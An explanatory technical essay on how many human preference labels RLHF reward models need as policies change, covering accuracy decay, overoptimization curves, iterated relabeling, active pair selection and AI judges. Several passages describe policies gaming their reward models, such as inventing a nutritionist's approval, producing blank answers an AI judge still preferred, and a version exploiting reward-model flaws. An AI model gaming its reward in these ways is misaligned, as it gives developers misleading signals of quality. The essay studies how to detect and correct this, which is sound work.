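A policy keeps writing new texts, and people can read only a tiny share of them. Cursor's Tab model handled 400 million requests a day in September 2025. If judging one suggestion per request took ten seconds, keeping up would require about 260,000 people working 30 hours a week. Training runs produce fewer texts, but still far more than raters see. Anthropic's policies answered about 506,000 training prompts in 2022, while five weeks of labeling at the company produced 22,000 comparisons.

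A reward model needs new labels only when the distribution of the policy's outputs (which kinds of text it writes, and how often) changes in a way that the existing labels don't cover.

Suppose an assistant has answered a million requests for recipes. The answers differ, but they are all short numbered lists like the ones raters compared, and clear steps and correct quantities still make an answer good. They may need no new labels. Then, during training, the policy starts adding a line saying that a nutritionist has approved the recipe. The reward model gives the line a high score because raters had liked answers that sounded well informed. Correcting this one new behavior may take many comparisons, across many kinds of dish. Otherwise, the reward model might learn to give low scores to every answer that sounds well informed.

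A reward model can sometimes learn a lot from a few labels. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a small reward model on ten comparisons from a dataset about safety. It then picked the better answer in 82–86% of 7,500 other pairs, depending on which ten comparisons it had seen. The task was unusually easy, since a model trained with labels from the full dataset got every pair right.

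In Meta's work on AI characters, one new habit was that the model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The reward model was biased towards English answers to these prompts. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and added training examples based on the failures. On a hard test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Other habits didn't need new comparisons. The model overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", so Meta wrote a program to remove them from the training data, which cut repetitive phrases by 60%. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, even though the researchers had removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. More labels on emojis couldn't have stopped the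 increase, because the reward model wasn't rewarding them.

A serious new flaw can also be hard to see in a reward model's average accuracy. For example, a reward model might predict raters' choices correctly 72% of the time on familiar pairs, but only 45% of the time on pairs where a new habit matters. If the habit matters in 10% of pairs, overall accuracy is still 69%. Training then makes the habit more common, because the reward model scores it higher. Once the habit matters in 60% of pairs, overall accuracy is 56%.

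### Accuracy on the next batch of labels

Meta collected Llama 2 comparisons every week because the policy's outputs changed as it improved, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on the new outputs.

*CharacterFlywheel* measures this loss. Meta trained a series of reward models, each on all the comparisons available by a certain date, and tested each model on the same four batches. The numbers below are the percentage of raters' choices that each model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In *static* comparisons, raters judged the last response in a finished conversation.

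| Static: reward model trained up to | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch | All data to 29 Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

In *interactive* comparisons, raters chatted with the character themselves and judged its responses after each turn.

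| Interactive: reward model trained up to | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch | All data to 29 Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| 18 October 2024 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| 18 November 2024 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 63.2 |
| 29 December 2024 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 65.0 |

The September model scored 72.5% on its own static batch but only 57.2% on October's. After Meta retrained it with the October labels, accuracy on that batch rose to 72.1%. On the October batch of interactive chats, the September model was barely better than guessing, at 50.3%, and retraining raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

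Meta released one new version between consecutive batches. If these results are taken at face value, one release eliminated about two-thirds of the September model's advantage over guessing in static chats and nearly all of it in interactive ones.

### Other explanations for the drop

Taking the drop at face value assumes that no reward model was trained on the test items from its own batch. Meta kept the conversations for some other tests separate from its training data but doesn't say whether it did so here. If it didn't, the 72.5% partly reflects memorization, and the real drop is smaller.

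Another experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* gives an idea of how much smaller. Three raters judged each pair, and the researchers set some pairs aside for testing. On test pairs where all three raters agreed, reward models that scored responses individually were right about 71% of the time. When the researchers picked one rater's answer at random, accuracy was only 59–60%, about the same as for a baseline that had not trained on these pairs. So if the monthly batches contained mostly clear-cut pairs, 72% is a plausible score on unseen items. If they contained ordinary single judgements, September's score on unseen items might have been about 60%, and the fall to 57.2% in October would be small.

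The September model's static accuracy on the three later batches was 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%, so the whole loss came at the first step. If the policy had moved steadily away from the September outputs, the model should have done worst on the December batch. The pattern would make sense if the model had already seen its own batch, or if each batch had peculiarities. But the interactive models scored only 61–67% on their own batches, which is low for models that had simply memorized the answers.

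The policy's outputs may have changed, but so did other things. Version 10, released on 30 September, could send a picture during a conversation without being asked. Meta also revised some of its questions to raters as it added features and found new failures, although it tried to keep the guidelines consistent. The responses being compared could come from a pool of models or from another model's rewrites, and the mix may have varied from month to month.

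Reward models can lose accuracy even when nobody is training a policy. Wu and Choudhury trained one on English answers to legal questions from Reddit, and it scored 60% on Korean translations, compared with 69% for a model trained on labels for the Korean versions. In a similar test, a reward model trained on tidied-up posts scored 71% on ordinary posts, compared with 77% for one trained on ordinary posts. A product that launches in a new country could therefore need a better reward model even if its policy stayed the same.

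Wu and Choudhury's method repairs some of this loss without new human judgements. It uses labeled text of the old kind and unlabeled text of the new kind to train the reward model to represent both in the same way. This raised accuracy on the Korean legal answers from 60% to 68%, almost as high as with Korean labels. The method helped much less when the task became harder. For a model trained on scores for short fragments of arguments that had to grade long student essays, it raised the correlation with human grades only from 0.52 to 0.58, whereas training on graded essays gave 0.86. A reward model may therefore need few new labels when the language or style changes, but it probably needs new human judgements when the criteria for a good answer change.

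Bai and colleagues also found that a change in the conversations could be mistaken for a failing reward model. Their reward model predicted much larger improvements during training than raters reported when they chatted with the policies. During training, a policy added one response to a conversation written by other models, whereas in the raters' chats, the models being tested had also written all the earlier replies. This difference explained a significant part of the gap.

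Whatever caused the drop at Meta, a reward model in use has to score outputs newer than its labels, so the relevant accuracies are the 55–62% for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, not the scores above 70%. Yet most of Meta's new versions were better than the ones before. One possible reason is that many of the comparisons were between responses of similar quality, and misranking those does little harm as long as the reward model ranks clearly better responses above clearly worse ones.

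### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Before a release, Meta measures the *win rate*, how often a reward model rates the new version's response above the old version's on the same prompt. It uses conversations with real users and internal ones, in which vendor staff and Meta's own teams chat with the characters. The table compares these win rates with the live-test results for all eight versions since the public launch.

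| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic, and it was the only version to reduce engagement depth. The margin of error is 2.7 points, so the true drop may be close to zero. Meta concluded that training had pushed the policy into areas where the reward model was unreliable, and decided that future win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%.

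These numbers provide little support for the ceiling. Version 14 was well above it at 68.1% but improved engagement depth by 11.2%, and version 11 was slightly above it and did even better. *CharacterFlywheel* nevertheless describes versions 13 to 15 as within the new limits.

The gap between the two win rates looks like a more useful warning. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version. A real improvement in the policy should show up on both kinds of traffic, whereas exploiting a flaw may work on only one. But one bad version isn't enough to set a threshold.

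The preference reward model may not have been the only cause of version 12's failure. Meta had also experimented with rewards based on predicted user reactions, such as a thumbs-up. After the failure, it stopped training the policy directly against these predictions and used them only to help select training examples.

### When two reward models begin to disagree

Meta found version 12's problem in a live test with users. A developer can look for signs of overoptimization earlier by checking one reward model against another, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022.

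In one experiment, researchers split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other only to score it. If both scores rise, the policy is probably learning something both halves of the labels support. If only the training score keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the reward model it was trained against.

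The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other one. By the time the problem showed up in the test, the policy had therefore written roughly 150,000 texts that no rater had judged. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The 150,000 figure isn't a safe limit. Both reward models learned from the same group of raters, who judged outputs from the same models. If those raters favored confident answers with broken links, both halves of the data would contain that bias, and the two models could agree on a bad score indefinitely. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive for this reason. A reward model could therefore become unreliable before the two models disagree. It could also become unreliable later in normal use, where it learns from all the comparisons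 instead of half.

A policy can also outgrow its reward model on some requests before others. An earlier Anthropic policy had harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the labeled data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores were still well within the range, so averaging the two would have hidden the problem.

New labels also become harder to learn from as the policy improves. Anthropic's final helpfulness and harmlessness reward model, trained on all the available data, was 74% accurate on test comparisons from the original model. Its accuracy fell to 70% on outputs selected by an early reward model and to 67% on outputs from policies trained in the weekly loop. Its training data included plenty of examples of all three kinds, so outdated labels can't fully explain the drop.

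### How fast quality falls after the peak

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their 2022 experiments, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, can also be used to estimate the cost of late labels. It becomes simpler if we measure distance relative to the point where quality peaks. At $c$ times the peak distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is

$$c\,(1 - \log c)$$

| Distance from the starting policy | Share of the peak gain |
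|---|---|
| Half the peak distance | 85% |
| The peak distance | 100% |
| 1.5 times the peak distance | 89% |
| 2 times the peak distance | 61% |
| 2.7 times the peak distance | 0% |

Gao and colleagues also found that without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If every step takes the same time and quality peaks after 20 hours, the policy still has 89% of its peak gain after 30 hours and 61% after 40 hours. By about 54 hours, it is no better than when it started.

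A short delay therefore does little harm, but a long one can erase the entire gain. Stopping early also loses little, because the policy gets 85% of the gain in half the distance to the peak. However, nobody knows in advance where the peak is, and the reward score doesn't show it.

The gain in quality follows a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, if the developer has the policy write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score instead of training the policy. This gain disappears at twice the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

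In these experiments, the more capable policy did not find flaws in its reward model sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although it had less to gain from the training. But these were the only two sizes tested. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may no longer hold for policies that can. Current models are far more capable than either policy tested.

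### Overoptimization across repeated rounds

These curves apply to a single, fixed reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of relabeling to see whether overoptimization goes away. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model labeled the pairs in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a smaller reward model on these labels and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

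Relabeling helped a lot. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, and the policy became worse than it had been before training. By the fourth round, the policies that restarted from the original model in every round stayed above that level even at such distances. (Anthropic's policies in 2022 typically stayed below a KL divergence of 100, though the figures aren't strictly comparable between different models and answer lengths.)

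Keeping the labels from every round worked best, but by the fourth round this meant training on four times as many comparisons. The version that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons is a better test of recent labels, because it had no more labels than in the first round. It also avoided the collapse, so the benefit must have come from having labels on newer outputs.

The improvements became smaller after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. This roughly fits the prediction by Gao and colleagues that the gain from $k$ rounds grows with $\log k$, since three rounds would then give 79% of the gain from four. But their calculation assumes that the policy continues from where the previous round ended, and in the most successful version of the newer experiment it started over each round.

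When Wolf and colleagues did let the policy continue, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. In the third and fourth rounds its average quality was no better than before training, even though its reward model had newer labels. By then the policy's answers had become less varied, so further training had a narrower range of answers to learn from. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies produced steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

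A delay in labeling can thus do lasting damage if the developer keeps training the same policy, because labels that arrive after the policy has overoptimized can correct the reward model without repairing the policy. Starting over avoids this but requires repeating the training. Anthropic trained a new policy in every round of its loop. Meta's process starts from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, which may be why version 12 did no lasting harm and version 13 had the largest gain in engagement depth of any version.

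These experiments were small, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. The simulated raters never got tired or disagreed with each other. The larger reward models did better, so the results may be too pessimistic for the much larger ones that developers use today. Meta's gains also didn't shrink steadily after three rounds, although its product and users were changing at the same time.

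Continuing to train the same policy from round to round probably looked worse than it has to be, because training ran for a fixed 6,000 steps and didn't stop when quality peaked. A developer who stops early enough could keep the same policy, but would need new labels more often.

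## How many new labels a correction takes

To correct a reward model, developers have to find what it gets wrong and then collect enough comparisons to fix the problem. The two steps can need very different numbers of labels. A fault that occurs in one answer in 100,000 takes about 300,000 random labels to find, but perhaps only a few hundred to correct once developers know how to provoke it. Developers will find a fault that occurs in half of all answers within the first few labels, but correcting it may take thousands if raters only slightly prefer answers without it.

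### Finding a fault

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a policy invents references. Raters check a random sample of answers, and the share with an invented reference gives an estimate of the true rate $p$. To come within a margin $m$ of the true rate with 95% confidence, the number of answers they need to check is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a rate of 5% with a margin of error of one percentage point takes 1,825 answers, or about 30 hours of work at one minute per answer. Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers to 7,300.

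The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs because it assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. The same 1,825 labels are enough to estimate how common a fault is in a training run of 506,000 answers, like Anthropic's, or across the 400 million requests that Cursor's Tab model handled in a day.

Rare faults are harder to find by random sampling. If a fault has rate $p$, the chance that none of $n$ random answers contains it is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% at about $n = 3/p$.

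| How often the fault occurs | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Work at one minute per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

The 5,000 hours in the last row are a week's work for 167 people at 30 hours each. If each answer took 15 minutes, the job would need 2,500 people. A fault this rare can still matter, because at 400 million requests a day it would occur 4,000 times a day.

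Raters also make mistakes. If they notice the fault only half the time, the numbers in the table double. If they report it in 1% of answers that don't have it, 300,000 labels produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real cases, and someone has to check every report.

Faults that come from overoptimization seldom stay this rare, because training makes them more common. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in small language models trained with AI judges in place of raters. In one run, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps, 59 after 200, and zero after 500. All 16 answers sampled at step 500 were blank, but the judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 70% of the time. Anyone who looked at a single answer at that point would have noticed the fault. At step 100, one sampled answer in 16 was blank.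 If that share was typical, checking about 50 random answers would have given a 95% chance of seeing a blank one.

Developers can also search where faults are likely, such as among answers with unusually high scores, answers on which two reward models disagree, or answers that users complained about. If one answer in 100 in such a selection has the fault, 300 labels are enough instead of 300,000. But this search misses faults that produce none of the signs used for selection, and it doesn't show how common a fault is overall.

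### Correcting a known fault

To correct a known fault, developers need pairs in which only one answer has it. If both have it, developers can't learn anything about the fault from the rater's choice. Suppose 90% of the new policy's answers contain unnecessary background, compared with 5% of the previous version's. If the two answers in a pair are independent, only 18% of pairs from the new policy will have the fault in just one answer. Taking one answer from each version raises that to 86%. For Llama 2, Meta drew the two responses from different variants of the model to make them more varied.

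Poor pairing can waste an enormous number of labels, as Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove. They study methods that favor answers whose quality is uncertain but might be high. In their example there are three possible answers, one good and two equally bad. If the good answer doesn't come up early on, one such method can go on comparing the two bad answers with each other. It favors them because it is unsure how they compare with the good one, but these comparisons can't settle that. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays poor for about

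$$\frac{1}{2}\, e^{\,r_{\max}/\beta}$$

rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If $r_{\max}$ is ten times $\beta$, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan's remedy is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this avoids the exponential waste, though only for a fixed list of possible answers without prompts.

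Good pairs are not enough if raters barely care about the fault. If they choose the answer without it a share $q$ of the time, their lead over an even split matches the margin of error at about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, q(1-q)}{(q-0.5)^2}$$

labels. That is 20 labels if raters choose the better answer 70% of the time, 92 at 60%, 380 at 55% and 9,600 at 51%. (For an 80% chance of a clear result, a developer needs about twice as many.)

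These counts are for one kind of request. If a reward model had to learn the same correction separately for 20 kinds of request, a 55% preference would take 7,600 labels, which a relabeling round of 10,000 would cover. In practice, a reward model applies some of what it learns about one kind of request to others, so it may need far fewer. At the low end, Wu and Choudhury's model learned from ten comparisons, but the distinction it learned was unusually easy.

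### Why additional labels bring smaller gains

In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of reward models by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds two points, a developer that starts with 100,000 comparisons gains about 0.3 points by collecting 10,000 more, and needs 100,000 more to gain the full two points.

Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection of comparisons for Llama 2. Their accuracy was still rising at the end, when the collection held more than a million comparisons, and larger models generally did better with the same amount of data.

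These curves show how average accuracy changes as a dataset grows, not how many labels it takes to correct a particular fault. Ten thousand comparisons of the newest outputs may help with those outputs far more than the curves would predict, as each month's labels seem to have done for Meta's AI characters.

Labels also lose value as the policy improves, because more pairs are near-ties. Meta asked its Llama 2 raters to rate how much better the preferred response was on a four-point scale. As the model improved, the share of pairs with the weakest preference rose sharply and the share with the strongest fell. Meta attributes this to raters finding it harder to choose between two good responses. The table shows how often Meta's reward models for helpfulness and safety predicted the raters' choices, each on its own kind of test data.

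| How raters described the preferred response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

More data can't remove all errors on near-ties, because raters agree less often when responses are similar. If raters pick the better response 55% of the time instead of 70%, establishing which response is better takes 19 times as many labels.

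Developers can sometimes improve a reward model with the labels they already have. Meta used the strength ratings in training, teaching the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two scores when the rater had marked a stronger preference. This raised helpfulness accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0% overall, and from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs. If doubling the data adds two points of accuracy, getting the same half-point overall gain from new labels would take about 19% more comparisons.

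### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

Updating the models more often may save far more labels. Asghari and colleagues tested this by training Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model in four ways. They had 200,000 training prompts and collected one comparison for each prompt they used.

The simulated rater was a reward model that Google built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked each winner at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so its choices were noisy like a person's.

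1. The *offline* method collects every comparison on the original model's responses before any training starts.
2. The *periodic* method collects 25,600 comparisons before training a reward model and a policy. The new policy writes the responses for the next 25,600. Each round trains both models afresh on all the comparisons so far.
3. The *online* method makes small adjustments to the existing reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulated rater compares two of them, picked at random.
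4. *Information-directed exploration* works like the online method but picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

To measure that uncertainty, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network predicts which response will win, and the method selects the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would teach the reward model almost nothing, while comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be useful.

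In earlier online methods, performance collapsed after a number of updates. Stopping sooner or learning more slowly avoided this but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. By extrapolating from curves fitted to their results, Asghari and colleagues projected that their method with one million labels would match the offline method with one billion.

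The 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. It depends on the offline curve holding for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. For the saving to grow from tenfold to 1,000-fold, the number of offline labels needed to match the new method would also have to grow about 150-fold with each tenfold increase in the new method's labels.

The tenfold saving in labels is a measured result, but the simulator that supplied the labels also judged the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's weaknesses would have counted as better. The experiment measured general improvement over the starting model, so correcting one fault in an already well-trained policy may need more or fewer labels.

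The periodic method is closest to how Anthropic and Meta worked. Asghari and colleagues report that it did much better than offline collection, but don't say how many fewer labels it needed. At 20,000 labels, it was still in its first round of 25,600, so it was collecting the same data as the offline method. A developer who labels in large batches therefore can't count on a tenfold reduction in labels.

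### Small rounds need a short turnaround

The 313 rounds of 64 comparisons would take six years at one round a week, the interval between deliveries in Lambert's example contract, or 13 days at one round an hour. At one minute per comparison, judging each round takes only about an hour, so almost all of the six years would be spent waiting.

For short chat replies, a developer could run the rounds much faster. Eight raters can judge 64 pairs in eight minutes. If updating the models takes another seven, each round takes 15 minutes and all 313 take about 78 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The raters would be idle for almost half of that time, but the developer would have to pay only eight people.

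For tasks that take 15 minutes, 64 experts could judge one pair each per round. With another seven minutes per round for updating, the 313 rounds would take about 115 hours. At $100 an hour, including waiting time, paying the experts would cost about $736,000. At the same rate, paying for 200,000 offline labels would cost $5 million, with one judgement per pair. The fast method would be much cheaper if the tenfold saving also holds for real people, but all 64 experts would have to be available at the same time.

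The periodic method tolerates delay better, but each round needs many more labels. At one minute per judgement, 100 raters each working 30 hours a week could supply 25,600 usable labels in about half a week, with three judgements per pair and 80% of pairs kept. At 15 minutes per judgement, they would need eight weeks.

### What theory promises for well-chosen labels

A developer can also save labels by choosing which outputs people judge. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the number of human comparisons need not grow with the number of outputs the policy produces during training. Their procedure keeps every reward function that fits the human answers so far. When the policy produces a new output, the procedure checks whether these functions nearly agree on the output's score relative to one fixed reference output. If they do, training uses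 that score and nobody judges the output. If they don't, people compare the output with the reference several times, and the procedure discards the reward functions that don't fit their answers.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the procedure needs at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

human comparisons. Here $d$ measures how complex the possible reward functions are. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $d$ is roughly the number of features. The error in the reward that the training algorithm can tolerate is $g$, so halving it quadruples the number of comparisons. Finally, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts score differences into choice probabilities.

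The proof assumes that the true human reward is one of the functions in the original set, that developers know the curve, that its slope never gets too close to zero, and that raters' repeated answers about the same pair are independent. The bound depends heavily on the slope. On the Bradley-Terry curve, the slope is about 0.197 at a score difference of 1 but only 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so allowing differences of up to 5 instead of 1 makes the bound about 875 times as large, other things being equal. Nobody has a reliable value of $d$ for human judgements of text, so developers can't use the bound to work out how many labels to order.

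In theory, too, near-ties greatly increase the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many labels it takes to predict the preferred answer correctly in every pair of a fixed set. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that there are no exact ties. The number of labels a pair needs is proportional to one over the square of the margin between its two answers, so pairs closer to a tie need more labels.

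In one of their examples, all pairs are unrelated and clear-cut except for a single near-tie. With 100 pairs and a margin of 0.1 for the near-tie, a method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels. A method that stops asking about pairs it has already settled needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

### Choosing pairs in practice

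Experiments with language models are less encouraging. Oh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that first picks the prompts the policy is least certain about, then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection did better than active selection for all three policies. With random selection, the policies' win rates against their starting versions were 85.5%, 85.1% and 68.5%, compared with 78.5%, 66.4% and 65.1% with active selection. When a strong reward model from Skywork was the judge, two policies did about equally well with either method, and the third did better with random selection.

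Active selection did help prevent collapse. With two of the weaker judges, the policy based on Gemma lost 10 to 12 points on standard tests of general ability under random selection, but almost nothing under active selection. These are averages of three runs that varied greatly, so one collapsed run could account for much of the loss.

Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time. A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. This is a good argument against active selection when an AI judge supplies labels cheaply and quickly. If an expert needs 15 minutes per pair, three minutes of computing would be worth spending to save even a few labels, but in most of these experiments active selection didn't save any.

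In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that some methods of selecting responses to compare failed and others succeeded. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection method picked two of them, and an AI judge chose the better one. Training with DPO on randomly selected pairs raised the average score on four tests by 0.046, where 1 is a perfect score. Three established active methods raised it by only 0.016 to 0.023. Two of these are designed to find the best responses, so they often paired two strong ones that were nearly tied.

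The researchers' own two methods, which pick pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, raised the average score by 0.120 and 0.127. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they did better than random selection with 60,000.

That saving applies to DPO, which has no separate reward model. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models, they needed about 40,000 well-chosen comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. This figure is more relevant to relabeling, where the labels train a reward model. Even a third may be optimistic, because 30 models of very different ability offer many pairs with large gaps in quality, while two outputs from the same policy are usually closer.

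The apparent contradiction between these results and Zhao and Jun, whose method concentrates on near-ties, comes from a difference in goals. Their method aims to predict every preference correctly, which requires labels on the close cases. Teaching a policy to behave differently seems to work better with clear contrasts, such as an answer with a fault next to one without it.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, show another reason not to choose what to label by uncertainty alone. They chose which situations to label with rewards in recorded behavior from reinforcement learning tasks, not text. In their navigation example, the most uncertain situation can be far from any good route to the goal, so labeling it hardly helps. Their method selects situations that are uncertain and can also lead to promising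 ones. With few labels, its results came close to those from labeling everything. For a language model, this would mean concentrating labels on uncertain outputs that an improved policy is likely to produce.

In the DeepMind, *Random Is Hard to Beat* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, AI models supplied all the labels, so the savings with human raters remain uncertain. Selection by uncertainty can also miss errors that the models make confidently. All 100 of DeepMind's small networks might confidently give a high score to a recipe that cites approval from an invented nutritionist, and the method would then be unlikely to select that recipe for rating. A developer with 10,000 labels could use 8,000 on selected pairs and 2,000 on random outputs. Those 2,000 would be enough to measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point.

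## Using AI judges, rubrics and user reactions in place of human labels

An AI judge can label a pair of answers for a few cents or less, so a developer can afford to label every output the policy produces during training. The developer then needs to know whether the judge's labels are right. People can help by correcting doubtful labels or by writing criteria that the judge applies to many answers. Some developers also train on the reactions of users, who don't have to be paid and always see the current model.

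### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dataset can be as good as a fully human-labeled one even when people label only 6–7% of it. The method has four steps.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and of what makes an answer good.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels. It learns the pattern behind most of them, so a label that breaks the pattern stands out.
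3. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice. Pairs at the top keep their labels. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the pairs next to those.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that look safe. Then the ranking starts again.

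Xu and colleagues tested this on comparisons of Anthropic's chats and Reddit summaries. On the chats, GPT-4o's labels gave an accuracy of 74.7%, and adding human labels for 6% of the pairs raised it to 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. When they repeated the procedure without human labels, accuracy stayed at about 75% for five rounds.

They then trained policies on the finished datasets. The table shows how often another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each policy to the model it started from.

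| Labels used in training | Anthropic chats | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The experiment took its "human" labels from the two existing datasets rather than collecting new ones. Because both datasets are known to contain many mistakes, the researchers first reversed the labels that contradicted the predictions of a reward model trained on the full dataset, which were 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. This probably removed mistakes, since a policy trained on the revised chat labels did better than one trained on the originals. But it also means that the simulated raters almost never gave an answer that is hard for a reward model to learn. Real raters would, so 6% is probably a best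 case.

Collecting human labels in small batches also takes time. By default, each round used human labels for 1% of the full dataset, or about 1,600 chat pairs, so reaching 6% took six rounds. At a one-week turnaround per round, this would take six weeks. Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit from very small batches and recommend about two larger ones.

The method has a more serious weakness if GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently. Suppose it always labels answers with invented references as better. The reward model learns this pattern, so its scores strongly match GPT-4o's labels on those pairs. The pairs then rank at the top, where people check few labels. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but it is less than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most 161 chat pairs. If 2% of the top labels were wrong for this reason, the sample would contain about three of them,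 which would look like ordinary noise.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 that predicts which mix of human and AI labels will train the best reward model, rather than looking for mistakes. The team collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs and trained reward models on different mixes. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from the kinds of pairs that people had labeled. The best mix used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and beat the all-human dataset.

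Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately sensitive or moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need human labels, and that the most complex ones are as hard for people as for models. If so, relabeling by people may help less on the hardest expert tasks, where human labels are also the most expensive.

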